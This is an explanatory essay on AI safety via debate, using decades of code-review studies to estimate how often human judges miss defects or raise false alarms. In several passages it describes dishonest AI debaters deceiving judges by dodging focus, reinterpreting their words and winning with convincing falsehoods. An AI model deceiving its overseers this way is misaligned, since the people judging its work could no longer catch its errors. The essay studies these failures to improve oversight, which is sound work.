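# Human error rates in code review and what they imply for AI safety via debate

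## What a debate asks of its human judge

AI safety via debate, or debate for short, is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a training method. The winner of each debate gets a reward and the loser gets an equal penalty, so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. The hope that honesty wins rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

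Whether that claim holds depends a good deal on the judge. The judge has to be right often enough about the small questions that a debate leaves over, but doesn't have to be able to do the debaters' work. Experiments with human judges of debates are few and recent, but software engineers have studied how well people find faults in code since 1976, when Fagan described formal code inspections at IBM. Their records are some of the best evidence on how often careful people miss a mistake they are looking straight at.

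### One program, two AI systems, one function

Suppose a bank asks an AI system for a program that computes loan repayments up to the year 2110. The system produces 10,000 lines of code and a claim that the program is correct. Nobody at the bank will read all of the code carefully. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenAI, warned that autonomous coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee.

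So the bank gives the program to a second AI system and rewards it for exposing a fault. The second system may agree that the program is correct, and then there is no debate. Here it disagrees and points to an eight-line function that returns the number of days in February. The function returns 29 for every year divisible by four, including 2100, but the second system says February 2100 has 28 days. The first system replies that every fourth year is a leap year, so the function is correct.

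The human judge now rules on those eight lines and on nothing else. If the function is faulty, the second system wins and the bank rejects the program. If it is sound, the first system wins. The small question that remains for the judge once the debaters have narrowed their dispute is the final question. (Technical papers often call it a "leaf", because they draw an argument as a tree of claims and sub-claims, and the judge looks only at the tip of one branch.)

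A judge who half remembers the calendar may lean toward the first system at this point. The second system can still answer that a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, which 2100 is not. The judge then only has to check the division. Irving and colleagues let a debate run until one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. They advise against stopping when the judge feels able to decide, because a judge can feel quite sure just before hearing a statement that would change the decision.

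Their own example is a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, the other says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem, and they argue until the dispute comes down to one logical step that a person with basic mathematics can check. The first debater has to commit to the place of the *first* mistake, because otherwise it could attack one lemma after another until the judge made an error. The bank's second system likewise has to stake the whole debate on its one function.

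*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports experiments with a setup similar to the bank's arrangement. People who could not program answered coding questions with the help of two language models, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for an incorrect one.

A verdict also has effects beyond its own debate. Irving and colleagues meant debates mainly for training, after which the system can answer without an opponent. To save human time, they suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The predictor could then learn a judge's mistake about leap years and repeat it in debates that no person sees.

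### A source of answers that is sometimes wrong

Theorists of debate usually model the judge as something that takes a question and returns an answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use an oracle that returns 0 or 1 for each question, and they ask how much work the debaters must do to bring it the right question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that such analyses treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct. That simplification is reasonable for studying the debaters, but in the bank example it would count the judge as correct even if they said 2100 was a leap year.

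Studying how human error affects debate requires a model of the judge that allows for mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a simple one. It models the judge as a function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. The judge may give different answers to the same question, and even the most probable answer may be wrong.

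On a yes-or-no question about a function, a judge can be wrong in two ways.

| | Judge says "faulty" | Judge says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| The function is faulty | Correct verdict | Miss |
| The function is sound | False alarm | Correct verdict |

The miss rate is the share of faulty functions that the judge accepts as sound. The false alarm rate is the share of sound functions that the judge calls faulty. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can replace the other, and a single accuracy figure can't replace them. If a fraction q of the functions are faulty, and the judge has miss rate m and false alarm rate f, then the judge is wrong in a fraction qm + (1 − q)f of cases. When one function in ten is faulty, a judge who calls every function sound is right 90% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%.

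Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided plain accuracy for this reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested AI models as judges of debates over code. They also argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches a system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward the system had earned. (They call the first error a "false positive", which in work on code review would more naturally mean a false alarm.) This difference holds for the system that writes the answers, but it is probably smaller in a debate where both sides are in training and one side's loss is the other's gain. There, rejecting a right answer also rewards the critic for inventing a fault, and accepting a wrong one penalizes a critic that pointed out a real fault.

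A judge can accept a false claim or fail to accept a true one, and reducing one error can easily increase the other. Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a single AI system through a series of small checks, and they set a separate limit on the probability of each error. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives the person another chance to make a mistake that keeps a true claim from being accepted.

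Studies of code review mostly report the detection rate, which is the share of defects that a review finds, rather than the miss rate. For one function with one defect, the two rates add up to 100%, provided the reviewer calls the function faulty exactly when they find the defect. They don't add up to 100% for a whole program, because a reviewer who finds six of ten defects still correctly calls the program faulty despite overlooking four. Predictions of debate verdicts based on review data have to allow for this difference.

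The other distinction is whether an error repeats. Suppose the judge misreads "divides by 4" as "divides by 400" and passes the function. Another judge would probably not make the same slip, nor would this one the next morning. A wrong verdict that varies like this between judges or occasions is a random error. Suppose instead that the judge believes every fourth year is a leap year. Many people do, and if most of a panel shares the belief, polling the panel won't correct the mistake and will make it look like a consensus. A wrong verdict that most judges would repeat on the same question is a systematic error. In the notation above, H makes random errors on a question when it gives the right answer more than half of the time but not always, and a systematic error when it usually gives the wrong one.

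Repetition helps with the first kind of error. Irving and colleagues list a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges among the possible remedies for weak judging. Voting can turn weakly good judgements into strong ones, but it can also make weakly bad judgements worse, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) notes with reference to Condorcet's jury theorem, a classical result about majorities. UK AISI makes a similar distinction in its sketch of a debate safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. Random errors should average out over training, so the institute worries only about systematic ones. That seems right for training, where thousands of verdicts contribute to the result, but it is less reassuring for the bank, which has one program and perhaps one verdict.

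### The argument from code review

The case for expecting human judges to be good enough has four premises.

1. People miss many defects when they review a large amount of material.
2. They do better on small pieces that they read slowly.
3. Debate reduces a dispute about something large to a dispute about a small piece.
4. The error that remains on the small piece is within what the debate protocol tolerates.

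If all four hold, a person who would fail at reviewing 10,000 lines of code may still succeed at judging a debate about them.

Researchers have measured the first two, mostly by giving people ordinary code and counting the defects they find without being told where to look. The bank's judge has an easier job in that the second system has already said where to look and what is supposed to be wrong, but a harder one in that a capable opponent is explaining why nothing is wrong. Zhang and colleagues add that splitting a review into smaller checks can make each check easier but also introduces new sources of error. In code, for instance, eight lines can be correct by themselves but wrong in the program if some distant part of it passes them a year in a different format.

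The premise that debate narrows a dispute has been proved, but only within formal models. In the model in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step, the other points to a single error, and the judge checks only that place. Real arguments are harder to narrow. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes work at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions. In free-form debates, the dishonest side could often ignore a request to focus on one point, pretend not to understand it, or steer the discussion elsewhere. Stricter formats made the debaters pick one claim and argue about that, but a dishonest debater could then exploit ambiguity by reinterpreting their own words when challenged.

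Code should leave less room for this than physics in prose, because the February function either returns 29 for 2100 or it does not. But narrowing also requires the honest side to be able to find the fault. The bank's second system might detect that the repayments are wrong without being able to identify which function causes the error. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues were using, an argument stands if the opponent cannot point out a flaw in it, so a flaw that nobody can locate benefits the dishonest side. For ordinary debates, then, the narrowing is partly inferred from the models.

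The last premise rests entirely on inference. It compares the judge's error rate on final questions with the error rate the protocol can tolerate, and code review provides at most an estimate of the first. Irving and colleagues argued from their complexity-theoretic model that there is "some threshold of judge performance" above which the ability of the AI systems is practically the only limit on debate. They left open whether people are above it. UK AISI includes good human input among the assumptions of its safety case, and lists how to tell what level of systematic error is low enough as an unsolved problem. Barnes and colleagues set a target for their own experiments that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They chose this figure as a level at which honesty would have a clear advantage, and did not derive it from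 any protocol's error tolerance.

The judge's error rate also depends on which questions are counted. UK AISI assumes that the human judge, H, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. This distribution could be the mix of questions that people normally meet, or the mix that reaches the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. UK AISI stresses that the two can be very different. A judge with a low error rate on the first mix could do badly on the second if the debaters' questions cluster in the small region where people go wrong. Ordinary code review provides evidence about something like the first mix.

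### The opposing reading

The same records can support the opposite conclusion. If professional engineers overlook many defects in code they have every reason to read well, human judgment seems a poor basis for the safety of AI systems. Someone who holds this view can accept that people do better on small pieces and still think they don't do nearly well enough.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, reaches a similar conclusion about software, though not about debate. He argues that mandatory human review of code written by AI agents gives no meaningful assurance and cannot keep up with the volume. He says reviewers end up rubber-stamping code because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. He proposes having an independent AI agent review the code instead.

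*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. It removes a strong judge's biases and adds reasoning ability that the judge lacks, but it magnifies a weak judge's weaknesses, because the debaters learn to win with convincing falsehoods. If debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, a judge slightly below it could leave the bank not just without assurance but worse off than with no debate at all. The paper calls this threshold model only an intuition. The region between clear success and clear failure could be wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

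Monperrus's objection is weaker against debate than against ordinary review, because his reviewer faces a whole change on a screen and the judge faces eight lines. Debate largely removes the excuse that scrutiny takes too much effort, but the judge may still be tempted to approve code that looks right, as the February function does. Monperrus's alternative also relies on human judgement, since he still wants a person to step in when the agents flag uncertainty or when a change carries a high risk. That person would see fewer cases than a reviewer does now, and many would be cases that the AI systems could not settle among themselves, which is much the same position as the judge's in a debate.

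## What share of defects reviewers find

The claim that people miss many defects rests on measured detection rates, all of which depend on the total number of defects present. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) defines the "error detection efficiency" of an inspection as the errors it finds divided by all the errors in the product before the inspection. Inspection records show how many errors were found, but the total is hard to obtain because it includes errors that nobody has noticed yet.

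Fagan wanted the rate so that a team could estimate how many errors an inspection had missed. If inspections usually find half of the errors, and one inspection finds ten in a module, then about ten more probably remain. The team can then test that module more thoroughly or rewrite it. For debate, the same rate gives a rough first estimate of how often a person reading faulty code will miss the fault.

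### Counting defects that nobody has noticed

The cleanest way to measure what share of defects reviewers find is to plant the defects. If researchers put ten faults into a program and a reviewer reports four of them, the detection rate for those faults is 40%. The rate may differ for faults that programmers make by accident, which may be subtler or more closely connected to the rest of the code. Researchers also have to be sure that each planted fault is a fault, so they tend to leave out debatable cases.

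Companies mostly estimate the share of defects that reviewers find by waiting to see which others turn up later. They add the defects found in review to those that testers and customers find afterwards, and treat the sum as the total. This method uses real defects, but the total leaves out any that nobody finds, which makes the review look more effective than it was.

Capture–recapture needs neither planted defects nor a long wait. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. For code, two reviewers read the same program separately. Suppose the first finds 12 defects and the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which is half. If those 12 are a fair sample of all the defects, the second reviewer found about half of everything,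 so the total is about twice 10:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects the two reviewers found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about four of the estimated 20 remain undetected. The estimated detection rate is 60% for the first reviewer, 50% for the second and 80% for the pair.

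The estimate assumes that one reviewer's success with a defect tells us nothing about the other's. That is rarely quite true, because some defects are obvious to everybody and some are hard for everybody. Suppose the program also contains ten defects that neither reviewer is able to recognize. The three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and the pair found only 53%. Shared blind spots make the estimated total too low. (Two reviewers who look for different things have the opposite effect, because they overlap less.)

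### Fagan's 82%

Fagan's best-known figure, that inspections found 82% of a program's errors, comes from counting the errors found later. Fagan worked at IBM, but two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote the program in COBOL in 1975. It had 4,439 statements, excluding comments. Groups of three to five people inspected the design and then the code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit tests, which run the parts of a program separately, revealed another 8 per thousand. Nobody found any more during acceptance testing or the first six months of use. The inspections therefore found 38 of the 46 errors per thousand statements, or 83%, which Fagan printed as 82%.

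The figure overstates the share of defects that reviewers find, partly because it is calculated as if no errors remained in the program after six months. A February function like the bank's could wrongly give February 2100 a 29th day, and the error could go unnoticed for decades unless somebody tested that year.

How much this matters depends on what share of defects the unit tests find. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, found that tests detect about 50% of defects on average. He also quoted a rule of thumb from Capers Jones, a software-measurement specialist, that programmers' ordinary unit tests seldom find more than 25%. Applying these shares to Aetna's 8 errors gives the following totals.

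| Share of the remaining errors that unit tests found | Errors present per thousand statements | Detection rate of the inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Fagan's assumption) | 46 | 83% |
| 50% | 54 | 70% |
| 25% | 70 | 54% |

The last row is probably too harsh. It would mean that more than a hundred errors, or 24 per thousand statements, stayed hidden through acceptance testing and half a year of use. The middle row leaves about 36 errors in the whole program, which is easier to believe if most of them affect only rare cases.

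The 82% also covers two group inspections, whereas a debate may have one judge who looks once. In a second case Fagan mentioned, from systems programming, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. He noted that each inspection must have found less than that. The two-thirds figure excludes any errors users found after release.

The people in these inspections studied the design beforehand, along with lists of the errors that recent inspections had found most often. In the meeting, one of them paraphrased the program, covering every branch at least once, while a trained moderator kept the group focused solely on finding errors. Most reviewers work with much less support, so the Aetna result is better evidence of what a well-run group can do than of what an individual reviewer usually does.

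### From 8.5% to 92.7%

Most of the results Wagner collected for reviews and inspections are much lower. The share of defects found ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%. He used "inspection" for any reading of documents to find defects, so the figures cover requirements and designs as well as code.

The mean is only a rough guide. Wagner often lacked the sample sizes, so he gave every value the same weight, although some came from single experiments and others were already averages. He offered the numbers as rules of thumb for planning quality assurance. The range is probably more informative, since it shows that human reviewers have no single detection rate that could be applied directly to debate.

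One source of the spread is the mix of defects. Wagner describes the difficulty of a defect as a function θ(i, t), the probability that a technique fails to find defect i when people spend effort t on it. The detection rate in a study of n defects should then be about

1 − (1/n) Σ θ(i, t)

where the sum runs over all the defects present. The same readers will get a higher rate on a program whose defects happen to be easy. Wagner gives values by defect type from one experiment, by Basili and Selby.

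| Type of defect | Share that readers missed |
|---|---|
| Computation (a wrong calculation) | 29.1% |
| Initialization (a wrong starting value) | 35.4% |
| Interface (a mismatch between parts of the program) | 53.3% |
| Control (a wrong condition or branch) | 57.2% |
| Data (a wrong use of a data structure) | 79.3% |
| Cosmetic (such as a misspelled message) | 83.3% |

Using the same method, these readers would find about 68% of a program's defects if half were computation defects and half were initialization defects, but about 34% if half were interface defects and half were data defects. The February function tests the wrong condition, so its defect would probably count as a control defect, a type the readers missed more than half the time. Wagner warns against generalizing from one experiment, and the exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously, but some types of defect are probably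 easier to see than others.

The share of defects found also depends on effort, the amount of code and the speed of reading. Wagner's survey combines formal inspections, in which people prepare on their own before they meet, with walkthroughs, in which a moderator leads an unprepared group through the material. It also combines different reading techniques, such as working through a checklist. He did not separate these, because most studies gave too little information about them.

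The share of defects found also depends on the number of reviewers. If five people each found 30% of the defects, which is Wagner's median, and did so independently, together they would find 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This is almost exactly Fagan's figure, though the match is partly luck, because real reviewers are not independent and Aetna's groups were sometimes smaller. Still, a group can find more than 80% of defects when each member finds far less than 50%. A debate with a single judge depends on the individual rate.

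Finally, the studies count the total number of defects differently. An experimenter who plants 20 defects divides the number reviewers found by 20, even if nobody ever finds half of them. A company that waits for defects to turn up divides by only the number that did, so it would tend to report a higher rate even with identical reviewers.

### Reviews that are not mainly a search for defects

Most of these figures are older, and review has changed since. Fagan's groups met in a room only to look for errors. Today a programmer usually submits a change through a web or desktop tool, and one or more colleagues comment on it when they have time. If such reviews find few defects, that may be because the reviewers had other aims, in which case the results understate how well people can find defects.

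There is good evidence that reviewers are often doing something other than looking for defects. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers as they reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most important motive people gave for code review, but only a small proportion of comments were about defects, and most of those concerned minor, low-level logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge through the team and produced better solutions to problems. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), reported that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about long-term maintainability.

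The 15% figure is not enough to support that paper's title. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post on Entropic Thoughts, correctly objects that the figure does not measure the detection rate. Suppose reviewers leave 100 comments on a program, and 15 identify real defects. The reviewers found 75% of the defects if the program had 20, but only 10% if it had 150, and the share of comments that identify defects is 15% in both cases. A team that often comments on naming and style will have a low share of defect comments no matter how well it finds defects.

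Monperrus relies on the same Microsoft paper when he says human reviewers are unreliable at catching deep logical bugs. Bacchelli and Bird's finding about low-level slips supports his view better than the 15% does, but it also has two possible explanations. The reviewers may have missed the deep defects, or the changes they read may have contained few of them. We can't tell which is right from a count of comments.

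Another approach is to look at the defects that get past review. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) studied Qt, a software toolkit, and the Chrome browser. They asked whether review measures, such as the number of reviewers or the length of the discussion, help explain how many defects users later report in each component. They found no direct link. Statistical models without the review measures fitted the data as well or better, and a component's size and earlier defects mattered more.

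That result suggests that more review activity doesn't mean fewer defects, but it doesn't show that reviewers find none. Chrome requires a review for every change, so the data include little unreviewed code for comparison. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey of 327 studies from 2013 to 2025 by Yang, Gao and colleagues, repeats an earlier finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. If review caused the whole difference, it would be stopping about half of the faulty changes. It may well stop fewer, because unreviewed changes probably differ from reviewed ones in other ways too.

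A more direct test is to tell reviewers what to look for and see whether they find more. Fagan already believed that people "have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively". In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this by giving developers a code change that contained security vulnerabilities. Some developers got no special instructions. Others were told to focus on security, and some of these also got a security checklist, one version of which was tailored to the flaws in the change.

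Simply asking reviewers to focus on security raised the probability of detection eightfold. The checklists, including the tailored one, brought no significant further improvement.

So ordinary review can greatly understate people's ability to find defects, because a developer who overlooks a vulnerability may not have been thinking about security. The judge of a debate knows there may be a fault and only has to decide whether there is one, so the instructed groups are the better comparison.

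The effect may be smaller for ordinary bugs, though. Security is easy to forget in a routine review, but the developers Bacchelli and Bird studied already named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. The objection also barely applies to Wagner's figures, because his survey covers reading that aims to find defects, so the people behind his median of 30% were mostly looking for them.

Whether reviewers recognize a flaw also depends on how familiar it is. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 146 participants, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Participants detected the flaw much more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. The researchers then prompted them about the flaw and had them review the code again. The prompt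 helped, but many participants still could not detect the flaw when it did not lead to a well-known kind of attack. A debate judge may likewise do well on faults that resemble a famous example and much worse on others that are no more complicated.

### False alarms

All of these figures concern defects that are present. A judge also has to recognize sound code, and studies of review seldom measure how often people mistake it for defective code. In Fagan's procedure, the group pursued a question until it recognized an error, which the moderator then wrote down, so questions that proved unfounded were not counted. Wagner reports that on average 66% of the warnings from three automatic Java tools were false positives, but he gives no such figure for human inspectors.

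This is understandable, because a mistaken comment in a normal review takes the author only a few minutes and a reply to resolve. In a debate, a judge who mistakenly calls a sound function faulty can make the wrong side win.

Czerwonka and colleagues report something close to a record of false alarms. When reviewers had never worked with the part of the program under review, the code's author considered only 33% of their comments useful, compared with about 67% by their third review of the same part. Some of the comments judged not useful were presumably false reports of defects, but others may have been correct and unimportant, and authors are hardly neutral judges of criticism.

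Researchers have counted false reports properly in experiments with written requirements. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), pairs of researchers checked every defect that inspectors reported. Inspectors who used a new reading technique made an average of 4.5 false reports, against 6.0 for those who had only a general list of security requirements. In another trial, the averages were 1.7 with the new technique and 5.4 with one in which inspectors read the text as an attacker would. The reading technique can evidently change the number of false reports by a factor of three.

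These are counts per inspector, however, and calculating a false alarm rate requires dividing by the number of sound items. A requirements document or a program isn't divided into items that are each either sound or faulty. A debate can be counted this way because the judge gives one verdict on one final question.

Detection rates are also harder to interpret when studies don't report false alarms. When 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A higher detection rate may therefore partly reflect a greater willingness to report problems rather than greater skill.

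An experiment with AI reviewers shows how strong this trade-off can be. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested its system's checks on 65 planted defects and 69 control changes without one. Automatic checks stopped some of the defects, and 47 reached the code review. Depending on the AI model, the reviewer detected between 31 and 46 of these and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The system's developers chose the model that detected the most defects, 98%, although it also rejected the most controls, 58%. This was reasonable for their purpose, because a false rejection only leads to another attempt. In a debate, a judge like this would side with the critic in more than half of the cases where the critic was wrong.

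The term "false alarm" is slightly imprecise here, because most of the objections to the control changes named real weaknesses in the code or its tests, though not planted ones. The chosen model also rejected 46 faulty changes, two of them for some reason other than the planted defect. A yes-or-no verdict would count those two rejections as correct.

A study from outside software reports both rates for people. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), an AI system rated teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated the twelve videos themselves. They then saw the AI system's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had shifted some of the scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI system could be wrong, but not that they had planted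 errors. The analysis used 26 planted errors and 80 scores that were correct to within one point.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors (a miss rate of 56%) and objected to 10% of the correct scores (the false alarm rate). They caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four, so they missed almost half of the errors even when the score was at the wrong end of the scale.

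The experts' overall accuracy depends on how many of the claims are false. About a quarter of the scores in the study were wrong. With that share, the experts' verdicts would be mistaken in 0.25 × 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.10, or roughly 21% of cases, which is barely better than the 25% they would get by accepting everything. If half of the claims were false, they would be mistaken in 33% of cases, against 50% for accepting everything. The rates of missed errors and false alarms also depend on which ratings count as objections. Counting an agreement of 3 as an objection would catch more errors but cause more false alarms.

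Teaching quality is more subjective than what a function returns for the year 2100. The experts agreed only moderately before they saw the AI system's scores, and a single researcher, who had seen the system's comments, decided the correct answers. Dong and colleagues did exclude planted errors that an expert couldn't verify from the video, which should have made the task fairer. Still, a judge of code probably has a more clear-cut task, so 44% may be too pessimistic for short functions.

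One error that nobody had planted is harder to dismiss as a matter of opinion. A video on cell division said that DNA is copied during prophase I, a stage of the division itself, when it is copied before the division begins. The AI system flagged this. All twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it. Capture–recapture with any two of them would have counted the error as absent.

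## How the amount of code, reading speed and fatigue change detection

The case for debate assumes that people find more defects in small pieces of code that they read slowly. That assumption combines the amount of code, the reading speed and the time spent reading, which simple arithmetic ties together:

lines read = lines per hour × hours

The amount of code, reading speed and review time are linked, so changing one changes at least one of the others. Someone with 400 lines to review can spend two hours at 200 lines an hour or one hour at 400. If reviewers miss more in long changes, they may have hurried, become tired, or lost track of how the parts fit together. A debate reduces the amount of code the judge has to read, which also lets the judge read slowly and finish before getting tired. A judge who glances at eight lines and rules immediately gets only part of that benefit.

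### Defects found per line

Several software companies recorded how fast their inspectors read and how many defects they found. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, collected some of these records to argue that companies should inspect spreadsheets as thoroughly as programs. The first three columns below give results from Basili and Perricone and from Russell, as Panko reports them. The last column multiplies speed by defects per line.

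| Source of the data | Lines read per hour | Defects found per 100 lines | Defects found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| | 150 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| | 200 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| | 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| | 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Russell's fastest reviews found only 22% as many defects per line as his slowest. In Basili and Perricone's data, the drop from the slowest to the fastest is 62%, but it is uneven. The number of defects found per line fell by a quarter when the speed tripled from 50 to 150 lines an hour, then by half when the speed rose by only another third. Differences between the programs probably explain some of this unevenness.

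These are defects found per line, so we can't calculate from them what share of the defects the reviewers found. If all the code was equally faulty and Russell's slow reviews found 80% of the defects, the fast reviews found about 17%. If the slow reviews found 30%, the fast ones found about 6%. The records fit either case. Panko estimates that programmers make errors in 2% to 5% of lines before testing. If 5% of the lines Russell studied had defects, his slowest reviews would have found 74% of them and his fastest 16%, but nobody knows whether the code was that faulty.

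The code may also have differed in defects per line. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, cite two studies in which difficult programs had at least twice as many defects per line as simple ones. People presumably read difficult code more slowly. If the code in Russell's slowest reviews had twice as many defects per line as the code in the fastest, the detection rate in the fastest reviews was 43% of the rate in the slowest, not 22%.

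Russell's reviewers found about six defects an hour at every speed. A company that wants to remove the most defects for its money could reasonably let reviewers read fast and cover more code. A debate judge can't do the same, because the debate depends on one particular piece of code and finding defects elsewhere doesn't help.

Panko's other second-hand figures show smaller effects. Ebenau and Strauss reported 1.3 defects per 100 lines in hasty inspections and 2.0 in others. Weller compared teams that prepared at less than 200 lines an hour with faster teams. Among teams of three, slower teams found twice as many defects per line (2.4 per 100 lines against 1.2). Among teams of four, they found only about a quarter more (3.1 against 2.5), perhaps because a fourth reader covers some of what the others skim.

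### Speeds with an estimated detection rate

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) gives figures closer to a real detection rate. Nichols, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, analysed 35 projects at three organizations where developers logged their time and defects as they worked. For each step, Nichols calculated the share of the defects present that were removed, though the number present depends on what later steps reveal.

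At the first organization, which makes avionics software, developers reviewed their own code at about 700 lines an hour and removed 14% of the defects. Peer inspections, in which colleagues read the code, went at about 200 lines an hour and removed 68%. Nichols credits the whole 14% to a static-analysis tool, a program that scans code for likely faults, which developers ran at about the time of their personal reviews. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show the effect of reading speed. The following rates leave out what the tools found.

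| Organization | Kind of review | Lines per hour | Share of defects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | Personal review | 709 | 0% |
| Avionics | Peer inspection | 214 | 68% |
| Business intelligence | Personal review | 332 | 24% |
| Business intelligence | Peer inspection | 64 | 63% |
| Design automation | Personal review | 126 | 24% |
| Design automation | Peer inspection | 161 | 37% |

The zero may partly reflect how the avionics developers logged their defects. In the other two organizations, personal reviews removed 24% of defects, although one reviewed more than two and a half times as fast as the other. Among the peer inspections, the fastest removed the largest share, so speed evidently doesn't explain the differences between organizations. Peer inspection removed more than personal review in all three, even in the design-automation company, where it was slightly faster. Having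 someone new read the code may therefore matter as much as reading it slowly.

The speeds are also hard to compare with a judge's. Nichols divides lines of code by logged effort, which includes time spent fixing defects. The logged effort probably also adds together the hours of everyone in an inspection. If so, two people who each read the same code at 400 lines an hour would be recorded as reading 200 lines an hour.

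Comparing the same kind of work by many people avoids some of these problems. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers record their own time and defects and review their own work. They found that review speed still affected the share of defects removed after they used statistical models to adjust for other factors, including the developer's ability.

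Ability needs this adjustment because it also has a large effect. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, an earlier dissertation that also used Personal Software Process data, found that program size, programmer ability and disciplined working all affected quality significantly, but years of experience did not. Anyone choosing debate judges should therefore be wary of relying on years of experience instead of testing how well candidates judge.

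The adjustment makes it less likely that slow reviews look better only because better programmers read slowly. It doesn't rule out that a programmer slows down after seeing something suspicious. These programmers also reviewed code they had just written, whereas a judge reads someone else's code.

### The rule of 200 to 400 lines and 60 minutes

The best-known advice on how much code to review is to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at once and to stop after about an hour. It comes from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. An article in CM Crossroads reports that 50 developers of Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code over ten months.

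Smart Bear Software analysed the data and also sold the review tool that the developers used. A book on code review by its founder, Jason Cohen, calls the project the "largest-ever case study of peer code reviews", as quoted in his interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. The company's website presents the study alongside a Cisco manager's praise for the product. The company had an interest in showing that short reviews with a light tool work well, though this alone doesn't make the numbers wrong.

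Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* quotes the main figures from the study's longer write-up. The analysts didn't fully trust the defect records in the tool, so they picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. They defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so making a variable name clearer would count. The reviews found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of them found none.

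Defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines, fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. The analysts treated density as a measure of how effective the review was, but they did not count the defects that reviewers missed. A low density could therefore mean that the reviewers overlooked many defects or that the code had few.

Density can also be misleading for short reviews. One defect in a ten-line change gives 100 defects per thousand lines, while a 2,000-line change would need 200 defects to match it. A very short change can only have a density of zero or a high one, so the highest values will tend to come from short changes even if reviewers are equally good at finding defects at every length. The average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, so some changes must have been very long. Some of these may also have contained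 a lot of moved or automatically generated code with few defects to find.

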